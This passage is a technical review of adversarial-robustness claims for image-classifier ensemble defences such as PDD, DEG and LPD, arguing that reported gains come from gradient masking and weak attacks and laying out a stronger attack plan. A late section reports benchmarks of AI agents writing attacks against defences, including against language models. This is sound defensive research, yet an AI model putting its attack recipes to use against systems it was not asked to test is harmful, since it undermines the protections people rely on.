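PDD with DEG beat ADP in 22 of the 27 white-box comparisons that Huang and colleagues report for three members. Four of the five exceptions are on Fashion-MNIST, which has only ten classes. The fifth is FGSM at ε = 0.04 on CIFAR-100, where ADP leads by one point. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, ADP did better in eight of the nine comparisons in the later paper and lost only under CW. This fits ADP's known weakness with many classes. PDD's advantage over ADP is therefore mainly on datasets with many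 classes, unless one trusts the CW results.

LPD beat PDD with DEG in every white-box comparison except CW on Tiny-ImageNet. That exception may be a copying error, because LPD has the same reported accuracy, 25.34%, under PGD at ε = 0.02. The Tiny-ImageNet figures for the other three methods exactly match those from 2021, so Wu and colleagues apparently compared a newly trained LPD ensemble with old results.

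Small differences in these results mean little. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, and Huang and colleagues give two figures for the same ensemble type under BIM at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-100, 34.0% in their main results and 30.9% in their ablation. The large gaps to the baseline are much bigger than the difference between those two figures.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to five did not improve PDD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD at ε = 0.02, which was 29.9% with three members and 29.8% with five. ADP's accuracy rose from 10.9% to 19.1%. If each extra member had its own weaknesses, an attacker would have to fool more networks, and accuracy should rise. However, the five-member ensemble also used 20 activation intervals instead of 10, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adding members.

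### Dropout and the gradient penalty separately

Huang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 with each of their two ingredients alone:

| Attack | Baseline | DEG | PDD | PDD + DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 29.9 |
| BIM, ε = 0.02 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 34.7 | 45.7 |

Penalising similar gradients by itself gave no protection against PGD or BIM, and added about five points of accuracy against JSMA. This counts against the simplest argument for the defence, that dispersing the gradients stops an attack.

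Another group, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), trained PDD and DEG ensembles to compare with their own method in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*. Under PGD at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-100, they measured accuracies of 21.8% for PDD and 2.3% for DEG, both within one percentage point of the 2021 figures. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, the penalty greatly reduced accuracy, with DEG at 6.8% and the baseline at 36.2%.

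Zhao and colleagues also attacked each member separately and measured how often the other members misclassified the resulting images. DEG's penalty is designed to make attacks transfer less between members, but with PGD at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-100, the average error rate was 73% between DEG members and 62% between ordinary members. These rates include images that the other members would have misclassified anyway. On Tiny-ImageNet, DEG lowered the rate from 54% to 47% at the same bound but raised it at ε = 0.04. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that gradient diversity does not sufficiently describe the diversity an ensemble needs.

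Huang and colleagues suggest that DEG adds seven points to PDD because it lets the members explore more of the feature space. The gain may instead come from the tiny gradients of PDD members. If the software's safeguard against division by zero takes effect, the members can reduce a positive computed cosine by shortening their gradients further, without turning them. DEG would then strengthen gradient masking when combined with PDD and do little on its own, which matches the ablation. Retraining with the gradients scaled to length 1 before computing the cosine would test this.

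### Transferred examples that beat white-box ones

A transfer attack that works better than a white-box attack is a sign that the white-box attack was badly run. Huang and colleagues built substitute ensembles from ordinarily trained VGG-16 networks, an older architecture unrelated to ResNet-18, and used them against five-member ensembles on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Baseline, white-box | Baseline, transfer | PDD + DEG, white-box | PDD + DEG, transfer |
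|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 24.0 | 42.9 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 13.5 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.8 | 34.1 | 29.8 | 42.8 |
| JSMA, γ = 0.05 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 46.3 | 43.2 |

Under FGSM, the baseline's own gradient fools it much more effectively than another model's gradient does, which is the normal order. The order is reversed for PDD with DEG. The gradient of an unrelated VGG-16 ensemble, taken at the original image, fooled the PDD ensemble more effectively than the PDD ensemble's own gradient. If the tests used all 10,000 test images, the difference of 4.2 points at ε = 0.02 is about six standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

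Very confident ensemble members would explain the reported accuracy under attack. If their gradients are so small that rounding errors determine the signs, FGSM adds something close to random noise, and noise of this size usually has little effect on accuracy. One could check this by replacing the gradient signs with random ones and comparing the accuracies.

The JSMA results are weaker evidence, because the baseline also shows the reversed order at γ = 0.1. Under PGD, both ensembles show the normal order. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, and the gradient may become useful again once the first steps have moved the image.

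An attacker could also run both versions of FGSM on each image and keep whichever succeeds. If the five-member ensemble classifies about 80% of unaltered images correctly, as the three-member one does, its accuracy against the combined attack would be between 15% and 46% at ε = 0.02. The exact value depends on how many images both versions fool, which can't be worked out from the published figures.

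### Accuracy above that on unaltered images

Some ensembles appear to classify attacked images better than unaltered ones. Under JSMA at γ = 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet, LPD scores 69.7%, compared with 64.2% without an attack, and PDD with DEG scores 65.8%, compared with 64.7%. In one of the transfer tests with PGD at ε = 0.01, described below, PDD with DEG scores 87.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 80% without an attack.

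The obvious explanation is a different set of test images. JSMA is slow, and researchers often run slow attacks on a sample. At this accuracy, a random sample of 100 images has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 5.5 points too high. But the exact figure for LPD is 69.68%, which is not a whole number of images out of 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000, so it would have to come from a sample of an unusual size or an average over several samples.

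The sample may instead have contained only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. Its size would then vary by method, so odd percentages would be expected. The 69.7% would be the share of those images that LPD still classified correctly under attack, and its accuracy over all images would be 0.697 × 0.642, or 45%. The baseline's 43.6% would become 29%, reducing LPD's lead from 26 points to 15.

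A third possible explanation is that the attack moved images away from the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Some toolboxes do this when the user does not supply the true labels. If the ensemble mistakes a picture of a goldfish for an orange, the attack pushes the image away from "orange" and may land on "goldfish". For LPD to reach 69.7% on Tiny-ImageNet this way, the attack would have to correct at least 15% of the images LPD had misclassified, even if it spoiled none of the correct answers. For PDD with DEG to reach 87.4% on CIFAR-100, the share would have to be about 37%, which is a lot for an attack that also makes correct answers wrong.

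Neither paper reports which images its attacks used or how it set the labels. Counting an image as a success only if the ensemble classifies it correctly both before and after the attack would remove the problem.

### Accuracy at very large bounds

Huang and colleagues repeatedly doubled the perturbation bound on CIFAR-100 and found that the accuracy of PDD with DEG under PGD reached zero only at ε = 0.32, about eight times the baseline's limit. Wu and colleagues report a similar limit for LPD. At ε = 0.32, each pixel value can change by up to 82 steps out of 255. An attacker can turn any picture whose values all lie between 0.18 and 0.82 into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing.

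The last bound before that was 0.16, or 41 steps. For comparison, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a single adversarially trained network of similar size that keeps 58.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 steps under much stronger attacks. Networks trained without adversarial examples are unlikely to keep any real robustness at five times that bound.

The attack itself may be too coarse at ε = 0.16. If each of its ten steps is a tenth of the bound, a common choice, then one step is almost as large as the entire perturbation in the main tests and can jump over a region where the ensemble is wrong. Steps of a tenth of the bound also limit the attack at small bounds. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel reaches the edge of the permitted range only when all ten gradient signs agree, and a single wrong sign leaves it at 0.8ε.

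This sign is weaker than the others because accuracy falls steadily as the bound grows, and a few per cent at ε = 0.16 would be close to the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes.

### Surviving an attack without a bound

The CW results are the hardest to trust. CW does not limit the size of the perturbation, so a successful one always exists, because the attacker could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. A properly run CW attack should bring any network's accuracy close to 0%, and the useful result is how large the perturbations had to be. The baseline and ADP did fall below 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But PDD with DEG kept 53.6% on CIFAR-100 and LPD kept 68.6% on CIFAR-10, which means that the attack failed to find a successful perturbation for most images, even though one exists.

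Huang and colleagues list a parameter of 0.01 next to the CW results for CIFAR-100 and describe it as an L2 norm, but it cannot be a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. PGD perturbations of length 0.4 left the baseline with 14.7% accuracy, so perturbations a fortieth as long could not have reduced it to 0.4%. Wu and colleagues repeat the Tiny-ImageNet results for CW but give the parameter as 0.10 instead of 0.01.

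CW minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f, and its most important setting is the constant c. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged gives a lower value than changing its label. The 2021 paper mentions "a modified binary search" for c but gives neither the search range nor the number of trials.

How large c must be depends on what f measures. As an example, we can multiply the logits of the member from the earlier example by 4. Before multiplication, its lead is 5.3 logits and falls by 4.8 per unit of distance. The table gives the approximate value of c above which the attack succeeds.

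| f computed from | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities | 3 | 1,600,000 |

The more confident member is slightly easier to attack when f is computed from logits, but when f is computed from probabilities, its slope near the image is almost zero, so the attack stalls within a distance of about 0.05 unless c is in the millions. It is easy to use probabilities by mistake when attacking an ensemble that averages them, because the ensemble has no logits of its own. If the researchers passed the averaged probabilities straight to the toolbox, a normal search for c would succeed against the baseline and fail against confident PDD and LPD members.

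This is a conjecture, because neither paper describes the output passed to CW. It would explain why ADP, which discourages extreme confidence, lost nearly all its accuracy under CW but did better than PDD under almost every other attack on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of steps would not strengthen the attack if c is too small.

### Substitutes trained with the same defence

Huang and colleagues did anticipate some objections. They knew that a transfer attacker might learn which defence was in use, so they also trained substitutes with the same defence as the target, on ResNet-34s instead of ResNet-18s. They call these attacks adaptive, though the attack itself was not redesigned for the defence. On CIFAR-100 with five members, PGD at ε = 0.02 left the following accuracies:

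| Substitute | Baseline | ADP | PDD + DEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16s | 34.1 | 37.4 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-34s with the target's defence | 3.9 | 27.8 | 77.6 |

The 77.6% is the most impressive figure in the paper, and Huang and colleagues take it as evidence that adversarial examples transfer poorly between PDD ensembles. But a substitute that resembles the target should help the attacker more than one that does not. This is true for the baseline and ADP, but far from true for PDD.

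The likely reason is that PGD also often fails on the substitute, and images that do not fool the substitute will rarely fool the target. A sensible attacker would choose the VGG-16s, which reduces the advantage over the baseline to 9 points at ε = 0.02 and 2 points at ε = 0.01. Separating the two explanations would require the success rate of each attack on its own substitute, which the paper does not report.

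Wu and colleagues also report a much higher baseline accuracy under this kind of attack than the earlier paper, while PDD's figures are unchanged. At ε = 0.02, the baseline rises from 3.9% to 56.6% and PDD stays at 77.6%, so PDD's lead shrinks from 74 points to 21. LPD is slightly behind PDD here, at 73.1%. At ε = 0.01, the baseline rises from 14.0% to 77.2%. Wu and colleagues describe their ensembles as having three members, so part of the table may combine new three-member results with old five-member ones.

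With VGG-16 substitutes, Wu and colleagues found larger gains than the earlier paper reported. Under PGD at ε = 0.02, accuracy was 40.3% for the baseline, 60.5% for PDD and 65.1% for LPD. These are the best evidence for the defence among the transfer results, because masked gradients in the target cannot weaken an attack computed on ordinary networks. However, Zhao and colleagues found PDD, DEG and ADP all within about five points of the baseline in similar tests with VGG-16 substitutes. With ResNet-34 substitutes, they again describe the improvement as marginal. They do not say whether those substitutes were trained with the target's defence.

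### More steps and a better attack

Huang and colleagues also raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 30 for BIM and PGD and from 1,000 to 2,000 for CW. They report that PDD with DEG still led the baseline by 14–50 points and ADP by 13–48 points. This is some evidence that the defence does not work only because the original attacks used too few steps.

The ranges still suggest a considerable loss of accuracy. They are reported without a dataset, but CIFAR-100 fits best. On Tiny-ImageNet, ADP was mostly weaker than the baseline under these attacks, so the smallest lead over ADP should have been larger than the smallest lead over the baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP beat PDD with DEG under some of the attacks. On CIFAR-100, with the original number of steps, PDD with DEG led the baseline by 27 to 53 points, and the smallest lead was under PGD at ε = 0.02. If the new minimum lead of 14 points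 comes from the same test, where the baseline's accuracy was already below 3%, the extra steps cut the accuracy of PDD with DEG from 29.9% to between 14% and 17%.

Zhao and colleagues ran the more informative test, which added Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is still rising. The table gives percentage accuracy for three-member ensembles.

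| Dataset | Attack | Baseline | DEG | ADP | PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | PGD | 36.2 | 6.8 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| | APGD | 2.7 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | PGD | 17.2 | 13.2 | 26.6 | 41.6 |
| | APGD | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | PGD | 3.1 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 21.8 |
| | APGD | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 0.02 | PGD | 7.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 21.8 |
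| | APGD | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.5 |

On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.02, about 85% of PDD's apparent robustness disappears. The ordinary PGD attack was too weak even against undefended networks, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.2% under PGD and 2.7% under APGD. An attack can break an undefended ensemble at ε = 0.02 and still miss most of the adversarial examples for a defended one, so the baseline's low accuracy is not enough to show that the attacks were strong, as Huang and colleagues had inferred.

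Under APGD, PDD was still more accurate than the baseline, DEG and ADP on every dataset and at every bound that Zhao and colleagues tried, beating the baseline by as much as 24 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005. They did not test LPD, and their PDD results match those of PDD without DEG, so they tested neither of the two best-performing versions against this attack. If PDD with DEG lost the same proportion of its accuracy as the tested version did on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.02, its accuracy would fall from 29.9% to about 4%.

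Even the remaining lead may be overstated, because basic APGD still follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which shrinks towards zero when the ensemble members are very confident.

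## Attacking the ensemble to test the claim

A better test of PDD and LPD would use an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to break thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, but not a strong enough one. Three of the defences were ensembles, including ADP. Huang and colleagues later adopted ADP's perturbation bounds and ten-step attacks.

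### How ADP fell from 48% to 0%

Pang and colleagues released a trained ADP ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, with a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's training loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work if run properly. Two published results also looked odd to them. At ε = 0.02, ADP was more accurate than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network (30.4% compared with 27.8%), and BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start.

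The step size can explain why BIM did better. The ten steps of ε/10 that Pang and colleagues used take BIM exactly far enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. PGD starts from a random point, which puts about half the pixels on the wrong side of their original values. Those pixels cannot reach the edge they are moving towards, even if their gradient signs never change. The average change to a pixel is then only three quarters of the permitted size.

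Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack on ADP, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three random starts per image | 7 |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0 |

More than 250 steps made no further difference. Unlike PGD, the boundary attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2019, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, in this case one made by PGD at ε = 0.15. It then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

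This kind of attack might suit PDD and LPD well. At the boundary, the correct class and a wrong class have the same average probability. With three members, this usually means that at least one has low confidence, and that member has a usable gradient even if the others are extremely confident.

ADP's accuracy halved between 50 and 250 attack steps, so the 30-step attacks that Huang and colleagues added were probably still too short. Their attacks are also less varied than they look, because FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the sign of the same cross-entropy gradient and all fail if that gradient is useless. Because ADP has no robustness left at ε = 0.01, outperforming it is weak evidence that a defence works.

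Another of the three ensembles failed for a reason closer to the suspected problem with PDD. Each member sorted the classes into two groups, and the ensemble combined their answers with an error-correcting code. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a clear sign of gradient masking. In the implementation, they found a chain of sigmoids, logarithms and a softmax that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing part of this chain and using a loss based on logits brought accuracy below 20% at ε = 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts, and kept any perturbation that worked at any step, which reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

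### Losses that work on confident networks

If PDD and LPD members are as confident as their tiny gradients suggest, the attack needs a loss that does not flatten out when the correct class is far ahead. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r-c}{t_1-t_3}$$

Here c is the correct class's logit, r is the highest logit of any wrong class, and t₁ and t₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 20 and the next two classes have 4 and 0. The DLR is −16/20 = −0.8. If we multiply all the logits by 4, the DLR stays at −0.8, while the cross-entropy falls from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻²⁸.

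The attack's loss can determine the measured accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 network, trained with an unusual loss, APGD left 89.5% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with a targeted version of DLR. DLR can also overestimate robustness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes an attack that splits the margin into its separate logits and brought one defence's measured accuracy more than 10 points lower than DLR did.

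Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by hand:

- APGD on the cross-entropy
- APGD on the targeted DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses only the network's output scores

APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

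AutoAttack needs some care with an ensemble that averages probabilities, because such an ensemble has no logits of its own. DLR loses its advantage when it is computed on probabilities, since those are already almost exactly 1 and 0. Square Attack has the same problem. In single precision, a member that leads by 20 logits gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so small improvements to the perturbation do not change the score.

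Taking the logarithm of the averaged probabilities helps the attack only at first. Suppose each of three members gives the correct class a lead of 20 logits, and the attack completely fools the first. The wrong class then has an average probability of 1/3, and fooling a second member would change the ensemble's prediction. But halving that member's lead, from 20 to 10, raises the average by only 0.000015. An attack that uses only the averaged prediction therefore gets almost no signal until the second member is nearly fooled.

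### Reweighting the members

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed an attack specifically for ensembles. They identified the flattening effect of averaged probabilities and the diversity of members' gradients as reasons why ordinary attacks fail. If three members have gradients of equal length that point 120° apart, the arrangement that minimises DEG's penalty, the gradients add up to zero, so an attacker who follows the sum has no direction to move in. Dropping any one member solves this problem, because moving along the sum of the other two gradients raises both of those members' losses.

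MORA does this gradually, by changing the members' weights at every step. Let s_y be a member's probability for the correct class and s_t its probability for the strongest wrong class. As long as the member is right, its weight in an ensemble of K members that averages probabilities is

$$w = \frac{1}{K}\,s_t\,(1+s_y-s_t)$$

and once the member is wrong, its weight is 0. The formula is the rate at which the ensemble's margin shrinks as the member's strongest wrong logit rises. A member that gives 55% to the correct class and 40% to a wrong one has a weight of 0.46/K. A member that gives them 98% and 1% has a weight of only 0.02/K. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever member is closest to changing its answer, then moves on to the next.

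The loss that MORA maximises is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(\kappa\,N\Big(\sum_k w_k z^{(k)}\Big)+(1-\kappa)\,N(z_E),\;y\right)$$

where z⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the logits of member k, z_E for the ensemble's output, and κ for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. N divides its input by the correct class's lead, and the attack treats both this divisor and the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. The division makes MORA suitable for very confident members. If two members have leads of 16 and 20 logits, both weights are tiny, but N restores the scale, and the weaker member still counts about 55 times as much as the stronger one.

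Yu and colleagues tested earlier ensemble defences, including Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss (GAL), on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. The table gives accuracy in percent for ensembles that average probabilities. PGD ran for 100 steps from each of five random starts, and the MORA column reports the version that also targets each wrong class.

| Defence | Members | No attack | Originally reported | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
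|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 |

The starting figure for ADP is lower than the 48% that Tramèr and colleagues began with, but both evaluations ended at or near zero. For the eight-member GAL ensemble, accuracy was ten points higher under AutoAttack than under MORA. In the three cases for which Yu and colleagues plotted the attacks' progress, MORA needed between 7 and 31 steps to overtake what PGD, CW and APGD had achieved after 500.

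DVERGE's results show that some kinds of diversity protect an ensemble. With eight members, it lost only four points from its reported accuracy, even under the strongest attack. However, the attack could change each pixel by only about 2.5 steps out of 255, and Yu and colleagues report that most of the ensemble defences they tested had almost no accuracy left at ε = 0.02. DVERGE also trains each member on images altered to exploit the weaknesses of the others. PDD and LPD do not, and Yu and colleagues did not include either in their main tests. GAL is the method in the table most similar to DEG, and it gave no real protection with three members, the number that Huang and colleagues mostly used.

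How an ensemble combines its members also affects its accuracy under attack. When Yu and colleagues summed the logits of the three DVERGE members instead of averaging their probabilities, accuracy under MORA rose from 25.3% to 36.8%, with no retraining. PGD alone then came within about a point of MORA, so the gap between the two attacks on the averaged version was largely due to the averaging. This suggests an easy way to attack PDD by computing perturbations on a version that sums the members' logits, then testing them on the real ensemble.

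A more specific attack is also possible. When three members are all extremely confident, averaging their probabilities gives nearly the same result as a majority vote, so the attacker has to make two of them choose the same wrong class. For a pair of members S and a wrong class t, PGD can minimise

$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{1}{a_k}\max\left(z_y^{(k)}-z_t^{(k)},\,-5\right)$$

where aₖ is member k's average lead on unaltered images, so that a member with larger logits does not dominate the sum. The −5 makes the attack stop working on a member once t leads the correct class by five logits. On CIFAR-10, there are three pairs and nine wrong classes, so a full attack takes 27 runs per image. Neither central paper reports an attack of this type.

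### Defences that AutoAttack overestimated

AutoAttack is accurate enough for many defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that running 17 attacks on top-ranked CIFAR-10 models lowered the measured accuracy by less than one point compared with AutoAttack. The most robust models that Croce and Hein tested all relied on adversarial training, which tends to leave gradients usable. AutoAttack's error can be much larger for other kinds of defence.

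One example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", the multi-layer defence that had 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 54.0% by running PGD for 500 steps. Attacking the version with a plain average then reduced accuracy to 32.6%, and averaging gradients over the defence's random choices reduced it to 27.5%. More steps, up to 100 random draws per step and a logit-based loss brought it down to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar sequence reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

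They also showed how to test an attack before trusting it, using a method that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby by construction. A good attack should find all of them, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation found only 60%. The same test could be useful for PDD, but the new layer may produce smaller logits than the old one, which would remove the problem that the attack has to overcome. The tester should therefore scale the new layer to make the members as confident as before.

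Attacks can have errors too. The attack in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the bound. They now save the altered images to disk and use a separate program to check the results against the original defence.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found an even larger gap in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, which set out to document gradient masking. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained the denoiser for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The denoiser hardly changed the images, yet a ResNet-18 with the denoiser kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1%, and PGD reduced it to 0% when the gradient computation skipped the denoiser.

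Choosing one of three such networks at random for each query also defeated Square Attack, under which accuracy was 74%. In the most extreme case, where the classifiers had first been given mild adversarial training, the random ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack computed on the classifiers without their denoisers reduced it to 18.2%.

A gradient-free search is thus a good check on a deterministic network but a poor one on a random system. Boytsov and colleagues note that people can create a random system by accident by leaving a PyTorch network in training mode, which keeps dropout on. Anyone who tests PDD in that mode could mistake the effect of random masks for the effect of diverse members.

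### A test plan for PDD and LPD

These cases suggest the following order of tests:

1. Run the same images through the ensemble twice. If the outputs are identical, the masks are off or fixed. If they differ, switch the network to evaluation mode. If the defender means the masks to stay on, average the gradients over many masks in every later test and use a smooth substitute for the jumps in the keep rate.

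2. Multiply the logits of an ordinary ensemble by 4 and run the original ten-step PGD on it. This makes the members more confident without changing what any of them has learned. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02 rises from the baseline's 7.5% towards the 33.9% reported for PDD with DEG, confidence alone can produce much of the published gain. If it stays near 7.5%, the gain must have another cause.

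3. Attack the PDD or LPD ensemble with the members' logit margins instead of the cross-entropy. Dividing each member's logits by a constant is an alternative, but it can change the averaged prediction, so the tester must check every perturbation on the original ensemble. A large drop in accuracy at this stage would confirm that saturation was hiding adversarial examples.

4. Increase the number of steps from 10 to 50, 250 and 1,000, with several random starts, until accuracy stops falling. If it is still falling at 1,000 steps, the result is only a loose upper limit.

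5. Run AutoAttack and MORA on the same images, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If MORA does much better than AutoAttack, conflicting gradients or averaged probabilities were probably getting in the way.

6. Run Square Attack on the logits, the boundary attack, and transfer attacks from ordinary ensembles. These should add few successes to those of the earlier attacks. If they add many, the gradients are still misleading and the tester should go back to step 3.

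7. Raise ε to 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The ensemble's true accuracy is then at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and any higher result proves that the attack has failed.

Results from the random ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues show why the last step is worthwhile. With their denoisers, accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace the whole image.

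The tests take little compute. Training three ordinary ResNet-18 members for one epoch on 50,000 images takes 54 seconds, so one attack step on 1,000 images should take about a second on the same graphics card. MORA needs at most about 1,400 steps, or 25 minutes, and AutoAttack at most about 4,900, or an hour and a half. If accuracy on the 1,000 images is 20%, its standard error is just over one percentage point.

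The APGD tests by Zhao and colleagues cover a small part of this plan. In them, PDD without DEG led the baseline by about 17 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. If most of that lead survived the other steps, PDD would offer modest but real protection at this bound, not much less than the three-member DVERGE ensemble. If PDD's accuracy fell below 1%, as ADP's did, the reported gain would be due to weak attacks. Results for LPD and for PDD combined with DEG could differ.

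### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, for example, only partly broke two defences that the team had broken completely by hand. But this argument is mainly about fixed attacks, whereas an AI agent can read the code of a defence and write a new attack for it, much as a human researcher would.

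*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can break defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 implementations of defences from published papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The best agent in the first version broke 11 of the 51 published implementations, and the best on the simplified ones broke 18 of the 24.

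The agents worked in four stages. The best agent got 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. When it had gradients that did not lead to adversarial examples, it never found the right fix. No agent reduced the accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" from 85.2% to below 83.7%, although human experts had reduced it to 11%. If PDD and LPD mask their gradients, they would have been difficult targets for these agents too.

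Agents improved quickly even within 2025. In the version of the benchmark presented at a conference that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Results from 2025 are weak evidence of what the much stronger agents of late 2026 can do. *Claudini* (2026), which describes agents that invent new attack algorithms against language models, proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

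The benchmark's criterion for success would be too lenient for PDD and LPD. In their designers' own PGD tests at ε = 0.02, PDD with DEG on CIFAR-100 and LPD on CIFAR-10 already lost more than half their accuracy. An agent testing these defences should instead try to reduce their accuracy as far as possible and compare the result with an ordinary ensemble's accuracy under the same attacks.

Most of the seven steps above use existing tools, so agents are well suited to running them. Getting a working copy of the defence may be harder. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, and the failures were mostly due to outdated libraries and missing instructions. This is probably less of a problem for PDD, whose code is public, than for LPD, where an agent without the original code would have to guess the constant γ.

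## How much protection diversity can give in theory

Even a perfect attack needs a larger perturbation when the members' gradients point in different directions. If the members respond linearly to small perturbations, the increase can be calculated with simple geometry and is modest.

### Members with equal margins

Let K members average their logits, and consider one image and one wrong class. Suppose that in every member the correct class leads the wrong one by m logits, and that the gradient of this lead has length G. The attacker does best to move straight against the average gradient, and the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has Euclidean length

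$$r = \frac{m}{\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k\right\|} = \frac{m}{G}\cdot\frac{K}{\sqrt{K+2s}}$$

where s is the sum of the cosines between all pairs of gradients. If the gradients are identical, r is m/G, the same as for a single network. If they are orthogonal, s is 0 and r is √K times as long. Three members therefore gain a factor of 1.73 and five a factor of 2.24, and a fourfold gain would take sixteen members.

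Ordinary training already provides more than half of this gain. For three ordinary members on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured a median cosine sum of 0.606, or about 0.20 per pair, which lengthens the perturbation by a factor of 1.46. Making the gradients fully orthogonal would lengthen it by only another 18%, or by 12% and 27% at the lower and upper quartiles of the measured sums. These figures are approximate because the published cosines are for loss gradients, while the formula uses margin gradients.

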